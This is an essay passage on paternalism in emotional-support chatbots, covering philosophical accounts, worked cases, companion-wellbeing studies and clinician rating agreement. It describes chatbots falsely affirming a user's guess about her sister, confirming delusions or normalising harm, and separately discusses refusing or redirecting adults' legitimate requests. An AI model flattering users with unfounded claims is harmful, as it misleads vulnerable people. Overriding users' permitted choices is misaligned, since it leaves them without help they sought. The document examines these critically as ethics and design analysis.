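In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because one believes it will be good for them. This definition is narrower than the everyday idea of acting against someone's wishes for their own good, because it requires some loss of liberty or autonomy.

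Soft and hard paternalists disagree about when such interference is justified. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him because he doesn't speak the language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go, while a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him. On the soft view, as Arneson (1998) puts it in *Paternalism*, interference is justifiable only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. Joel Feinberg's version lets others supply information or point out faulty reasoning, but requires them to respect whatever voluntary choice follows.

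The kind of mistake the person has made also matters. Mara may be wrong about why her sister cancelled, which is a question of fact. If she thinks a chatbot is all the company she needs, that is largely a judgement about how to live. Some paternalists would correct only mistakes of fact, and others would correct values too. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* also distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by the person's own standards, including those of her ideal self, from judgements that are mistaken only by someone else's. A company that appeals to Mara's own commitment to fairness has a stronger justification than one that appeals to its own idea of a healthy social life.

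### Whether declining to agree removes any liberty

Dworkin's definition probably does not cover the questioning reply. Mara can still believe what she likes about her sister, say so, and ask someone else. Dworkin discusses a father who doubts one child's sense with money and so leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to see what liberty the father took away. Mara likewise has no claim to a chatbot's agreement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin applies the same reasoning to warning labels on cigarettes, which he says do not interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy.

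The agreeing reply may be more paternalistic than it looks. Dworkin counts lying among the clear cases of interference, and one of his examples is a doctor who falsely tells a patient that an illness is not fatal, to prevent depression. A chatbot that tells Mara it knows her sister's motive, to make her feel better, comforts her but weakens her grasp of her own situation. She did ask for an ally, which is a kind of consent, but people who ask for an ally aren't usually asking to be told things nobody knows to be true.

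Other design choices do take options away from users. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes unjustified paternalism as replacing a person's options with a set that someone else thinks best, without adequate justification. Its example is an AI product meant to help people whose goals and values the designer doesn't understand. A single reply that questions Mara leaves her options intact, but a company that trains every version of its chatbot never to take a user's side has removed an option from millions of people, some of whom had good reason to want it.

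Secrecy also matters. Dworkin suggests that hidden influence limits a person's autonomy if learning about it would lead her to reject it and stop it from working. A chatbot that quietly steers Mara off the subject of her sister may fail this test. Saying "I'd rather not guess why she did it" passes, because Mara can see what the chatbot is doing and argue.

Dworkin's condition about motive also rules out some conduct that companies might call caring. If a company refers Mara to a counsellor mainly to reduce its legal exposure, it can't justify the referral by citing concern for her, because it didn't act on that concern.

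### The argument for overriding a wish

A reply can be disrespectful without restricting the user's freedom if it treats an adult's clear request as something to manage. To justify going against such a request for the user's own good, a company would have to show that complying would harm the user, that it could know this at the time, that refusing would leave the user better off, and that the benefit outweighs the disrespect.

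Whether compliance harms anyone depends on what it is compared with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) compares a design's effects with what would realistically have happened otherwise, either with no AI companion or with a differently designed one. An agreeing chatbot might help Mara compared with lying awake alone, but harm her compared with a chatbot that was equally kind and made no claims about her sister. Companies tend to prefer the first comparison, but the second is more useful for deciding how to build the system, because the company controls the design.

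Users at risk are also hard to identify. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector caught 90% of those users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 of the 150 at risk and about 1,000 others, so roughly seven in eight flags would be wrong. These accuracy figures are invented, but the same problem arises in detecting any rare condition.

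A false alarm matters far more when the response is a visit from the police than when it is a gentle question. So the more a response interferes, the more the company needs to know before using it. For the questioning reply to Mara, the company only needs to know that the chatbot can't determine why her sister cancelled.

Refusing a request can also do more harm than complying if the user leaves. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% of participants said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. The group was only about 33 of 202 participants, so the percentages are rough. If a chatbot turns away someone in that position, they may not talk to anyone else.

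One reply to this objection is that a chatbot can refuse a request and still support the user. It can decline to say that Mara's sister despises her, but keep talking with her and comfort her without bringing up therapy. This helps a good deal in Mara's case, but less when a user wants one specific thing and will go elsewhere for it, perhaps to a chatbot with looser rules. A company can't prevent that, and if it always matched the most compliant competitor, it would have no standards of its own. But it should count the users who leave when it measures the effects of its policy, because studying only those who stayed will make refusal look better than it is.

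The last step is to weigh the gain in the user's wellbeing against the disrespect of overriding their wishes. Followers of Kant often deny that this is possible, because overriding an adult's decision, however mistaken, treats that person as a means to their own good. A consequentialist would weigh everything together, but would have to avoid counting the same loss twice. If autonomy is part of wellbeing, its loss belongs in the estimate of whether refusing the request leaves the user better off, and should not be subtracted again as disrespect.

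A third approach is to consider what people would agree to in advance if they had suitable knowledge and motives. In Dworkin's seat belt example, people who know they undervalue future benefits might accept a rule that forces them to buckle up. Many people might also accept a chatbot that, at one in the morning, declines to endorse their guesses about other people, but they would be less likely to accept one that reports them to their families. But hypothetical agreement is easy to invent, so an instruction Mara had actually saved beforehand would count for more.

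### A suicidal user who asks for no referral

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is thinking about killing himself and asks it not to send him to anyone. Soft paternalism supports some intervention, because depression can make a choice less than fully voluntary. In Dworkin's version, people who know they are subject to depression would agree in advance to short interventions to establish whether they are depressed and, if so, to try to treat it.

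Concern for a user's wellbeing justifies some interventions more than others. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, the favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources. Participants were divided over immediately connecting the user to a human, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% last. Those at higher risk were less keen on resources and handoffs. A clinician might see that reluctance as part of the illness, but it might also reflect what people know about their own circumstances. One participant feared hospital admission because it would leave a husband with Alzheimer's with no one to look after him. The survey can't separate these explanations, and people ranking hypothetical replies may want something else in a crisis.

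Showing the man a crisis number after he asked the chatbot not to needs little justification if the chatbot keeps talking to him, because it takes nothing away from him. It may also achieve little, because professional referrals in the survey had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Varadarajan and colleagues propose testing replies that ask what makes human contact difficult, explain what would happen if the user accepted a connection, and help the user find a manageable next step. Contacting emergency services without the man's consent would be a real interference. Immediate danger to his life could justify it, but only if the company had good reason to believe he was in danger and some idea of what would happen when help arrived.

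Keeping him talking can be unsafe. In the survey, 66.7% of people with active suicidal thoughts, and 44.1% of those without them, said a chatbot had at some point normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. But among the 98 people who answered the relevant question, help with organising thoughts was the chatbot behaviour most closely associated with having delayed acting on an urge. These are correlations based on memory, but they suggest that a company focused on referral could neglect a more useful part of the conversation.

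### A user who wants a delusion confirmed

Suppose a woman writes that her neighbours are sending her messages through the radiator, and asks the chatbot to confirm it. The case for refusing is much stronger here, and it doesn't depend on overriding her wishes. She asks for confirmation because she wants to know whether it is happening, and a false yes would meet her literal request without telling her that.

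Refusing also doesn't restrict her liberty, and a false confirmation could do serious harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a company estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, approximately 490,000 people, show signs consistent with acute crises such as psychosis or mania. They report research suggesting that chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in already vulnerable people, but find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. The argument for refusing holds without proof that chatbots cause psychosis, because a false confirmation does her no good and might harm her.

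Delusions are hard to recognise because some people who say that a neighbour is watching them are right. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions about using AI for emotional support and identified a tension between validation and delusion, with community members sometimes endorsing a user's reliance on AI and sometimes challenging it. A chatbot can reply without deciding whether a belief is a delusion. It can say that it can't confirm what the user describes, that the experience sounds frightening, and that it would help to tell someone who can be there in person.

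She may feel disbelieved yet again and close the chat window. Psychiatrists disagree about how directly to challenge such beliefs, so a company can't assume that a firmer correction is safer. The risk that she will leave affects how the chatbot should decline to confirm the belief, but it doesn't make it reasonable to confirm the belief to keep her there.

### An adult who has chosen an AI companion

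A 61-year-old widower has tried clubs and dating. He knows that companion apps are software and has read about their risks, and he decides he would like to spend his evenings talking to one. Soft paternalism would not justify stopping him, because his choice is informed and voluntary. To overrule him, a company or lawmaker would have to defend hard paternalism and have good evidence that companion apps make people like him worse off.

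Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. People who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users. The association was stronger among those who used it heavily or told it more about themselves. But heavier use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. People with smaller social networks were also more likely to use it for companionship, and the researchers accept that low wellbeing may lead people to use companions rather than result from using them.

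A follow-up survey could in principle show whether heavy use or low wellbeing came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. How much people used the chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later wellbeing. There was a small indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavier use at the second survey went with lower wellbeing. Through this indirect link, each standard deviation of earlier use was associated with later wellbeing that was 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower.

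Zhang and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper that less time spent with people in person mainly explained the links between engagement and wellbeing. Their estimates don't show this very clearly. For intensity of use at the second survey, the path through in-person contact was −0.02 and the remaining direct association was −0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero but may not be zero. They also measured in-person contact only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbots displaced in-person contact or users turned to chatbots after losing company for some other reason. They lost 63% of the original participants, though they adjusted for differences between those who returned and those who didn't.

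Experiments address the problem of which came first, and so far their results look better for companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several. Talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based assistant did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students given a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general wellbeing than students not assigned the app. But in a study where people texted a partner every day, loneliness fell further among those randomly paired with another person than among those paired with an AI companion. That comparison slightly favored the human pairs, because they had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. The four-week steering-vector trial found no detectable effect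 on emotional or social health.

The experiments show short-term relief and little sign of lasting change, while the surveys show a small association with lower wellbeing, which could be a cause or an effect of using the app. This evidence is far too weak to justify keeping the widower from his companion. The peer-texting result is a good reason for a public service to offer lonely people human contact, but a weak reason to take the app away from a man who would otherwise spend the evening alone.

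Some people would still object that his companionship isn't real. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they were plugged into it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not merely feel as if they had. An important difference is that the widower isn't deceived. The app gives him conversation in the evenings, if that is what he wants, but it can't love him back. If he wants to be loved back, a company that encourages him to think the app can do so is harming him by his own standards. A list theorist may insist that he is missing out on friendship, which could be true and would be a good reason for his daughter to spend more time with him.

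The company still has obligations to him. It can tell him what the evidence shows, make it easy for him to leave, and avoid designs that increase his attachment without improving his evenings. His choice also needs to stay his own over time, since months of conversation could change what he endorses on reflection.

### Long-term aims and who would define them

The three cases concern single requests, but much of the worry about emotional support AI concerns what happens over months. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that preference training suffers from "alignment myopia", a narrow focus on immediate preferences, because it assumes that what people prefer now will benefit them later.

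They compare near-term benefits with long-term risks in four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. The benefits for relationships include companionship and a chance to practise difficult conversations. The risks include weaker social skills and less tolerance for friction with other people. For emotions, immediate relief may come with dependence and lower resilience. A thumbs-up records the relief but not any dependence that develops later.

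Denton and colleagues draw a warning from recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites. Platforms found that clicks were a poor guide to what users valued and began to aim for long-term value, but they mostly measured it by whether users stayed. A companion company could easily make the same mistake. If Mara wrote to her AI companion every night for a year, a company that measured success by retention would count her as a success.

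There is a strong case for considering the long-term effects of emotional support, because asking people a minute after they receive it can't show whether it helps them over a year. The evidence for particular long-term harms is weaker. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviours, that model behaviour is only one of several causes, and that people with moderate social networks may benefit from AI companions. Companies therefore have good reason to measure long-term effects now, but the case for training models against any particular effect is weaker.

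Training towards long-term wellbeing would also require someone to say what it is. Denton and colleagues describe the task as balancing several objectives across time. One simple way to write such a target is

J = Σₜ γᵗ Σₖ wₖ Wₖ(t),

where Wₖ(t) is how well the person is doing in area k at time t, wₖ is how much that area counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later effects lose importance. The system would aim for the largest J. With a low γ, the agreeing reply to Mara could win, because tonight's comfort is nearly all that counts. With a γ close to 1 and a large weight on relationships, the referring reply could win. Better data could show how each reply changes the Ws. No amount of data would supply the weights.

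Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period, by which values, and how the benefits and harms will be distributed. They don't want to replace immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of long-term welfare. Stating these choices would be clearly better than leaving them implicit in a reward model, but a company could state them all openly and still have no right to make them for its users. Denton and colleagues work at Google, which builds such systems, and their paper leaves open who should make these choices.

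*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define human flourishing, and lists as candidates individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions, or some combination. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* says that designing for wellbeing requires the knowledge of experts in each field and of people with lived experience. Mara could set some of the priorities herself. She may care more about her sister than about sleeping well, or the reverse, and nobody else is better placed to judge that. She can't easily judge how a particular kind of reply tends to affect people in her position over several months. Clinicians may know more about that, but their training doesn't tell them how much lost sleep a better relationship with her sister would be worth to her.

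## Clinical judgement as the guide

Clinicians have met far more people in distress than Mara has, and they often learn how those people were doing months later. A company that doesn't know how its chatbot should answer her could leave the decision to them. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Clinicians know what helps people in distress.
2. That knowledge carries over from treating patients to a chatbot's conversation with a stranger.
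3. Clinicians agree with one another enough to supply a standard.
4. The disputed questions are clinical rather than moral.

If knowledgeable clinicians disagree, the company has to choose which of them to follow, and so relies on its own judgement. If the dispute is about what matters most in Mara's life, even knowing the effects of each reply won't settle it.

### What clinicians know, and whether it carries over

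Clinical knowledge is most useful when a kind response can do harm. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask a chatbot ten times in one night whether their door is locked. Clinicians know that repeated reassurance tends to keep the checking going, even though a friend would offer it. Telling an anxious person to skip a party can do similar damage, because avoidance brings relief at first but more fear the next time. A company would struggle to learn about these harms from thumbs-up ratings, since users are grateful for the relief.

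*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. One psychiatrist interviewed for the paper put the profession's accuracy at 54% and was reluctant to hold AI to a much higher standard.

A therapist can watch a patient's posture, draw on years of history and ask again next week, while a chatbot often has only text. Guidelines for assessing risk are written for clinicians who manage someone's care over time, so they don't directly apply to judging a single reply. Another psychiatrist in the study described having to picture the person receiving each reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

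Clinical advice for chatbots is sometimes the opposite of the advice for therapists. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, report that guidelines for treating psychosis recommend encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and offering them other explanations. But the safety criteria they wrote for chatbots, with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists, count challenging or questioning a delusion as a fault. Both could be right, since a patient may accept a challenge from a trusted therapist but argue if it came from a stranger. If so, clinicians can't simply tell a chatbot to do what works in treatment.

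Clinicians also learn mainly from people who have managed to reach a clinician. The charity Mind reported in 2026 that, among people who had used chatbots instead of formal support, 18% couldn't get formal support, 11% said the existing options didn't meet their needs, and 31% preferred AI. A therapist's usual advice to seek professional help may be of little use to the first two groups, and the third has already chosen AI over professional help.

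According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), 80% of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. The survey was mostly about using AI in psychiatric practice, but judging what a chatbot should say to strangers probably requires at least as much familiarity with AI. Clinicians' knowledge of how distress works, such as how reassurance affects compulsive checking, seems to apply fairly well to chatbots, but their routines for assessing, referring and following up apply less well because a chatbot usually can't complete them.

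### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues tested whether psychiatrists agree about what makes a good reply. They wrote messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. In the vaguest message about drinking, the user mentions an after-work routine that has become more elaborate, while in the bluntest the user reports drinking far more than before and having terrible hangovers. Four AI models answered 90 messages each.

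Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scoring guide together and practising on other replies. Each then scored all 360 replies alone, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), on eight factors: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and boundaries. The boundaries score measured how clearly a reply explained the AI's limits and recommended professional help when needed.

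To measure agreement, the researchers used the intraclass correlation, or ICC, a form of inter-rater reliability for scores on a scale. Let V_replies be the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, V_raters the variation that comes from some psychiatrists scoring higher than others, and V_rest everything left over. Then

ICC = V_replies / (V_replies + V_raters + V_rest).

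An ICC of 1 means that one psychiatrist's score for a reply is enough to know the other two, and an ICC of 0 means that a single score gives no information about the reply. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor, and the figures here ran from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. With all eight factors pooled, only about 27% of the variation in scores came from the replies themselves.

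Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to between 0.223 and 0.556. By the same formula, a company would need about 32 psychiatrists for the average boundaries score to reach excellent reliability (0.75). That average would be stable, but it might not match the standard of any of the 32.

The ICC can be low even when raters give similar scores. If all the replies are about equally good, V_replies is small, and even minor differences between raters can outweigh it. This probably happened with the two harm factors. One psychiatrist's scores on them averaged 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, so they varied little between replies, and the three psychiatrists' harm scores were typically only about half a point from their joint average.

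That distance from the joint average was larger for replies about suicide (0.598 points across all factors), self-harm (0.566) and replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) than for replies about ADHD (0.461). The psychiatrists therefore disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD, even though lives are at stake and the guidelines are clearest there. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they tolerate and in how directive they think an AI should be. But the psychiatrists disagreed to some extent about every topic, and the gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.137 points on a five-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.024 to 0.256.

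### Three outlooks and one disclaimer

In interviews after the scoring, the psychiatrists explained what they had looked for. Psychiatrist A, who gave the highest average score (4.19), first considered whether a reply could hurt someone and was lenient toward replies that were merely limited. Psychiatrist B (3.76) wanted replies that would lead people to seek help, and worried that a safe reply could be "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Psychiatrist C (3.64) stressed culture, because a reply that suits one community may be completely wrong for another.

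A, B and C would probably find different faults in the replies to Mara. The questioning reply is unlikely to hurt her, so A would approve it. B might also like it if it kept her talking. C might want to know what a cancelled visit means in her family before suggesting there could be an innocent reason. The referring reply opens with "I'm an AI", which C would welcome, but B might expect Mara to stop reading there.

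The psychiatrists disagreed most sharply over whether an AI must say that it isn't a professional. Psychiatrist C gave high boundaries scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user of this, arguing that a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult, so it should always state its limits. Psychiatrist A judged what an AI could reasonably achieve in one reply, and was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C scored 332 of the 360 replies at 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A scored at 4.

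Jafari and colleagues may go too far in seeing this as a conflict of values that no further adjustment of the scoring guide would resolve. Their guide defined a 2 for boundaries as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits none of the levels, so C may have scored by the first half of the description and A by the second. Clearer wording would probably have brought their scores closer together, but it wouldn't have changed their disagreement in the interviews about what an AI owes its users.

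C's harm scores also make it harder to say that each of the three had a consistent outlook. C's scores were the highest, and on Jafari and colleagues' scale a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C seems to have been the least worried about harm despite being the strictest about disclaimers. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high scores to mean that C saw the most danger.

Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so differences in their scores could come from the outlook or the individual. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so some of the disagreement may also come from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own scoring. All three trained in the US. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask others to repeat it with more panels. It shows that a company can't assume that three qualified psychiatrists share a standard, but not how often panels disagree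 this much.

### Panels that agreed more

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement among clinicians. The study checked VERA-MH, a public test of how safely chatbots talk to people who may be suicidal. AI models played ten users with different levels of risk in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept to the limits of an AI. For each of these five areas, the top rating was "best practice" and the bottom one "high potential for harm". Between them came "suboptimal", for faults unlikely to hurt anyone, and the clinicians could also mark an area as irrelevant to the conversation. Their inter-rater reliability was 0.77.

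In the psychosis study, Reese and colleagues had two people judge 64 replies to messages from imaginary users with delusions or hallucinations. The raters answered seven yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the delusion and whether it failed to suggest professional help. The reliability of their ratings was 0.80. Clinicians had helped write the questions, but neither rater had clinical training.

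OpenAI asked clinicians who were helping it to retrain ChatGPT whether replies were desirable or undesirable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight factors, scored 1 to 5 | ICC of 0.087 to 0.295 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | Five areas, four categories | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 |
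| Reese and colleagues | 2 people without clinical training | Seven yes/no questions | Cohen's kappa of 0.80 |
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Desirable or undesirable | 71% to 77% raw agreement |

OpenAI's figure looks close to the two above it, but it measures something else. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same answer, and some of those matches would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

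κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose OpenAI's clinicians agreed on 74% of replies. If each of them called half the replies desirable, chance alone would make them agree 50% of the time, and kappa would be 0.48. If each called 80% of the replies desirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be only 0.19. OpenAI itself describes the reliability as "fair".

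Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement. In the VERA-MH study, pairs of clinicians chose the same category 83% of the time. Because they spread their ratings over four categories, chance would have produced only about 28% agreement, so alpha is only slightly lower, at 0.77. The ICC also depends on how far apart two scores are, so it falls when one rater is always a point stricter, even if both rank the replies in the same order. Subtracting one figure in the table from another therefore doesn't give a difference in agreement.

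Even so, the choice of statistic probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as that between 0.77 and 0.087. More likely, the VERA-MH rubric already contained answers to some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. Under that rubric, a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI is "suboptimal". A clinician who thinks such reminders are pointless still has to mark the chatbot down, and needs only to check whether the reminder is there. Psychiatrists A and C could probably have agreed on whether it was there without changing their views.

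Chi and colleagues' two clinically trained raters fit the same pattern. They agreed much more about soothing than about endorsing, which takes more interpretation to judge.

But the studies differ in other ways that could also explain the contrast. All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company whose staff ran the study, and Bentley and colleagues accept that a shared workplace culture may have raised the clinicians' agreement. The clinicians also trained for the task, received feedback after every 30 conversations, and rated whole conversations about a single kind of risk. To find out how much the rubric matters, researchers would have to give it to clinicians from different employers and schools of therapy, and ask whether they accept it as well as whether they can apply it.

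Clinicians at Spring Health also sometimes disagreed, most often over how well the chatbot guided users to human care. When two of them chose different categories, the most common mismatch (27.5%) was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", partly because one item on the form can move a conversation from the best category to the worst.

An AI model that used the same VERA-MH rubric as the clinicians matched their majority view (reliability 0.81) about as well as they matched one another. Applying a written standard therefore takes little clinical authority, most of which is exercised in writing it. The rubric drew on clinical guidelines, but also on comments from AI developers and people who have had a mental health condition or used mental health services.

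Different groups of clinicians can also help write contradictory standards. After its clinicians helped retrain ChatGPT, OpenAI published an example of a reply it wants ChatGPT to give a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply includes the sentence "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then offers breathing and grounding exercises and asks which part feels most frightening. The same reply would fail Reese and colleagues' criteria on at least three counts, because it challenges the delusion, gives advice other than a referral, and encourages the user to keep talking. A company could adopt either standard, find raters who apply it consistently, and truthfully call it clinically informed.

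### Where users and therapists agree

On many ordinary questions, clinicians and users agree about the reply. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 US adults and 23 licensed therapists compared answers to questions that people had posted on a public forum. Each question had one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, and the researchers didn't mention AI until the participants had finished rating. Both groups rated the AI answers clearer, more supportive and more respectful, and liked them more overall. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable.

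Yet about three quarters of the users said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist, and nobody strongly preferred an AI. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend AI even for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend it for the kind of advice people get in therapy.

The comparison put the therapists at a disadvantage because they had written fairly short answers on a message board to people they had never met. The ratings measure first impressions, not whether anyone got better. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since the comparison involved 23 therapists and models from 2024. But the same people liked the AI's answers and didn't want to rely on the AI, so the wording can't have been the main reason for their reluctance.

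A company that consults clinicians by having them score replies will collect opinions about tone and clarity, on which clinicians and users already largely agree. It may miss clinicians' worries about who notices when a user gets worse and who is responsible for mistakes.

Those worries came up again in a British Psychological Society survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, reports that 88% were concerned about lack of clinical oversight, 87% about inaccurate information and 80% about clients relying too much on AI, while 76% said AI was negatively affecting clients' wellbeing. Practitioners had seen a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support.

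Practitioners hear about this use first-hand. Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) describes an American survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists, at least a third of whom said that patients used AI for purposes such as diagnosing themselves or supplementing therapy. But if a chatbot helped someone enough that they never booked an appointment, no practitioner in either survey would know.

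Therapists also have a professional interest in how people judge a cheap alternative to therapy. The American Psychological Association, which ran the American survey, says AI tools work best as a complement to a relationship with a licensed professional. That may well be true, and the users in Wang and colleagues' study seem to want such a relationship too. But it doesn't help a company decide what its chatbot should say to Mara, who has no therapist and has asked not to hear about therapy.

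### Clinical questions and moral ones

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Many philosophers conclude that facts alone never settle what anyone should do. If they are right, clinical evidence can't settle the argument about disclaimers on its own.

Suppose a trial found that, for every thousand users, regular reminders of an AI's limits stopped one from becoming heavily reliant on it and led ten others to break off conversations they needed. A psychiatrist could say how bad heavy reliance usually is and what tends to happen to people who break off, but weighing the one against the ten requires a value judgement. The harms also fall on different people. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may alienate users who depend on easily available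 support, often because they can't get professional care, while looser ones may leave users confused about the AI's role.

Clinical safety tests already include some of these judgements. Under the VERA-MH rubric, missing a sign of suicide risk has "high potential for harm", while seeing risk where there is none is only "suboptimal". Most people would probably accept that ranking, but a false alarm may not seem minor to the people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey who feared what would follow if they told a professional.

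A clinician could answer that facts and values can't be cleanly separated. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that a word like "cruel" describes and evaluates at the same time, and that nobody can separate the two parts. "Supportive" and "overreliant" seem to work the same way. Clinicians use such concepts every day and see what happens when they get a case wrong, so they may apply them with more skill than most people. This is a good reason to listen to them about values as well as facts, but not to let them decide alone, because psychiatrists A, B and C all had that practice and reached different views.

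Agreement among clinicians wouldn't be enough to justify using their judgement as the guide either. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A panel of psychiatrists in 1960 might have agreed closely about how to answer a gay teenager in distress, but they would have been applying a value judgement that they mistook for a medical finding.

Critics also argue that psychiatrists have been too slow to believe their patients. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose truthful testimony a white jury refuses to believe. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic Injustice in Psychiatry*, argue that people with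 mental disorders are even more vulnerable to this injustice than people with physical illnesses. For example, when a patient complains that a drug makes life unbearable, the doctor may record the complaint as a symptom of the disorder.

A chatbot could repeat this injustice without any prejudice, by following rules that discount what certain users say. The existing tests might not catch it. Reese and colleagues based all their test messages on descriptions of patients with psychosis, and included none from people whose strange stories were true. A chatbot that answered every complaint about a neighbour with only a referral could therefore get a perfect score, even though it would respond the same way to a user whose complaint was true.

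Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Psychiatrist*, accept that psychiatric practice risks epistemic injustice but argue that most such charges against it are unfounded. Psychiatrists depend on what patients tell them, and good practice already obliges them to treat patients as trustworthy except in special circumstances. Kious and colleagues also warn that changing practice in response to the charge could harm patients. Their view is compatible with Fricker's definition, under which doubting someone is an injustice only if the doubt comes from prejudice. A clinician has good reason, for example, to disbelieve a severely depressed man who says that his children would be better off without him.

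This defence works best for a clinician who can examine the patient, talk to the family and change course next week. A rule in a chatbot applies to everyone who types something similar, and usually nobody checks afterwards whether it was right. Mara has said she doesn't want to hear about therapy. A therapist who knew her might know whether she was ashamed, had once had a bad counsellor, or just wanted to talk about her sister. The people who write the chatbot's rules can't know this, and if they class every such request as resistance to treatment, they will disbelieve many users who meant what they said.

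## Developer policy as the guide

A company that leaves Mara's case to clinicians still picks the clinicians, writes their instructions and decides what to do when they disagree. If it leaves the case to users, it still builds the settings they choose from. So companies decide a great deal whether or not they have any right to, though their defenders think they have some right.

One reason for a developer policy is that, without one, training data and the habits of raters will determine how a chatbot answers Mara. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that smarter models will still need rules. A capable model can work out the answer to a maths problem, but "be helpful and safe" has no single correct reading, so a model left to interpret it would be making the value judgements itself. Publishing the rules also lets outsiders challenge them. If ChatGPT tells Mara that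 her sister is heartless, she can look up whether that was a fault or the intended behaviour.

This is a decent argument for having written rules, but a professional body could write them too. The company is better placed to keep them up to date. OpenAI tries to describe the behaviour it wants from its models zero to three months ahead, and few outside bodies could revise a rulebook at that pace.

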